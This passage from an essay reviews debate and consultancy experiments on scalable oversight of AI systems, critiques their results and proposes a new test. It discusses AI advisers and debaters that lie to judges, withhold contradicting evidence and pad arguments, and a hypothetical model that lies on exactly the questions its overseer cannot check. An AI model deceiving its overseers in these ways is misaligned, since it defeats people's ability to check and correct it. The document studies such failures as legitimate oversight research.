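The replies that followed the opening statements made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. Earlier experiments had similar results. Cutting the debates in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and extra rounds in the hidden-story debates didn't help strong model judges and hurt weak ones. Letting human judges question the debaters didn't improve the judges' accuracy either. The theory requires debaters to narrow their dispute to a single leaf claim, but the debaters in these experiments didn't do so, and the judges formed an overall impression from the whole transcript.

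### People and models judging without a text

The closest recent test of unsupported assertion uses claims about science and technology. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten little-known topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in a pair, taking three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no text hidden from the judge, and the rules, as described, include no quotation check. Each human judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers recruited judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

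Carro and colleagues found that the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate (from 38 to 53 of 92 people). With an adviser instead of a debate (consultancy), it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. They conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, corrects human judgement.

These figures support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to. If the debate had only made people drop their first opinion and guess at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. The group with the adviser started at 51%, so random guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The final figures differ by nine points, which chance could easily produce with 80 to 92 people in each group. Taken alone, 53 right answers out of 92 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 67%. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When groups voted and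 more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Judges' confidence was also a weaker sign of accuracy than in the hidden-story debates. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts from people who were at least 75% confident, 94% were correct. Carro and colleagues used the same cut-off and got 74%. The questions and the scales differ, but this is what one would expect if checked quotations give people better reasons to be confident than unsupported arguments do.

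Language models gained less from the debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is about weaker models failing to correct their judgements through debate, but most of these models already knew the answers and finished well ahead of the people. Debate added little to what they knew, and sometimes persuaded them to abandon correct answers.

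To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told models to hold a false general view of the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. It had instructions to keep its assigned view unless the debate gave it strong reasons to change, so the result may partly reflect obedience. A developer who uses a model as a stand-in for human judges should still expect it to respond differently from people. In the hidden-story debates, people were right 88% of the time and the model judge 76%, and people tended to be underconfident while models were overconfident.

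A model judge's advantage disappears when the fact is nowhere in its training data, as with the truck's temperature.

### Evaluators who already know some answers

People can also seem to supervise an AI system well because they know some of the answers themselves. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight method had appeared to help. They suggest that the evaluators probably answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

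Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and a model gets 70% right on every kind of question. If she answers the ones she knows and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she is right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% of the time. This beats the model's score and looks like supervision, even though she accepts all the model's mistakes on the 60% of questions she can't answer. If the model improves to 98%, her combined score is 98.8%, so her knowledge adds almost nothing. If the model can tell which questions she can't answer and lies on those, she gets all 60% wrong.

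A judge in the truck case is always in the second group. Fictional stories mostly avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers in advance, although people who saw only the question and the two answers still guessed right 60% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with simple oversight methods and found no overall benefit from either. In the main experiment, people, including those in the control group, became more confident in the AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers say these results apply only to the methods and settings they tested. But the finding is worrying for a pharmacist who hopes to settle disputes with a web search, since a search can make her surer of a false claim.

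### How listeners respond to a fluent adviser

The consultancy baseline also tests persuasion, because the judge hears one knowledgeable speaker and no opponent. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4, a much worse liar, fooled them only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 was honest than when it lied, perhaps because its bad lies showed them which answer was wrong.

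Newer models are presumably better at lying, and selecting persuasive arguments improves them further. Training a model on human approval applies the same kind of selection. The advisers needed verified quotations to win the judge's trust, but they still misled people by leaving out the lines that would have proved them wrong. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts that Khan and colleagues analysed, the judge had failed to get the adviser to reveal this evidence. In 14%, the judge believed the adviser without any plausible evidence.

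When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, model judges preferred the longer ones, even when they were worse. A liar who can invent facts freely can always make an argument longer, whereas an honest debater has to find more true things to say.

An adviser can mislead a judge without intending to. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* includes a version in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. A developer who rewarded the adviser according to these verdicts would therefore reinforce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the mistakes but sometimes rejected a right answer.

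In the science experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Together with the results on online research, this suggests that people can feel better informed after hearing or reading more, even when they aren't. None of these experiments measured how many of the speakers' statements were false, so they don't show whether the most persuasive speakers were also the least accurate.

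### Which experiments test an uncheckable claim?

The experiments differ in how a lie can be exposed.

| Experiment | What the judge lacks | How a lie can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories with quotations | The story | The opponent quotes a line that contradicts it |
| Hidden stories with arguments alone | The story | It contradicts itself or sounds implausible |
| Programming and puzzles | Skill or time | The judge tests the answer |
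| Scientific claims | Background knowledge | It conflicts with something the judge knows or can work out |

None of these experiments isolates a factual assertion that the judge has no way to check. In the hidden-story debates with quotations, the honest debater can nearly always show some relevant evidence, so the 88% figure doesn't estimate how often Alice would win the argument about the truck. The experiments on scientific claims come closer, but those claims are public facts that connect with other things people know.

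The closest experiment to this situation is the arguments-only version of debate used by Khan and colleagues. However, the judge was a language model, the debaters had no practice at lying, and the questions were about plots in which one event bears on many others. Khan and colleagues expected a serious problem, because a debater without verified evidence could make up a story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to discover this.

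### The same debates under three rules

A direct test would use the same stories, questions, debaters and judges under three rules:

1. **Checked quotations.** Software marks each quotation as verified or unverified, as it does now.
2. **Unchecked quotations.** Debaters can put anything in quotation marks, and the judge knows that nobody has checked it.
3. **No quotations.** Debaters can describe the story only in their own words.

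A fourth group of judges would answer without a debate. The difference between the first two rules would measure how much the check helps judges. If judges did equally well under the second and third rules, an unchecked quotation would be no more useful to them than any other claim, as the theory of cheap talk predicts. The comparison between the third rule and no debate matters most for the truck. If the debaters lie as well as possible, the hidden-coin argument predicts that the judges won't do better than their best guess without a debate. If they do better, the actual debaters are leaving clues when they lie.

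The researchers would have to generate new debates for each rule. Removing the labels from existing transcripts would test how judges react to missing labels, but not how liars behave when they know that nobody can check them. The researchers would also have to select or train the debaters to win under each rule. Otherwise a good result under the third rule might mean only that the models were poor liars, as GPT-4 was in 2023.

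The questions should cover some isolated details, such as the colour of the door, as well as motives and plot. The hidden coin is like one of those details, and honest debaters may do much better on questions about motives and plot.

If people get 60% right without a debate, as they did in 2024, and 70% right with a debate under the third rule, the experiment would need about 350 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many judges answered the same few questions. That number is feasible, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in total. Suitable stories are harder to find, as they found only 200 questions that they could use with people.

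Since the researchers have the story, they could also check every statement in the transcripts. They could count how many false claims each debater made, how many the opponent challenged, and how many the judge believed. This would show whether the winners made more false claims than the losers.
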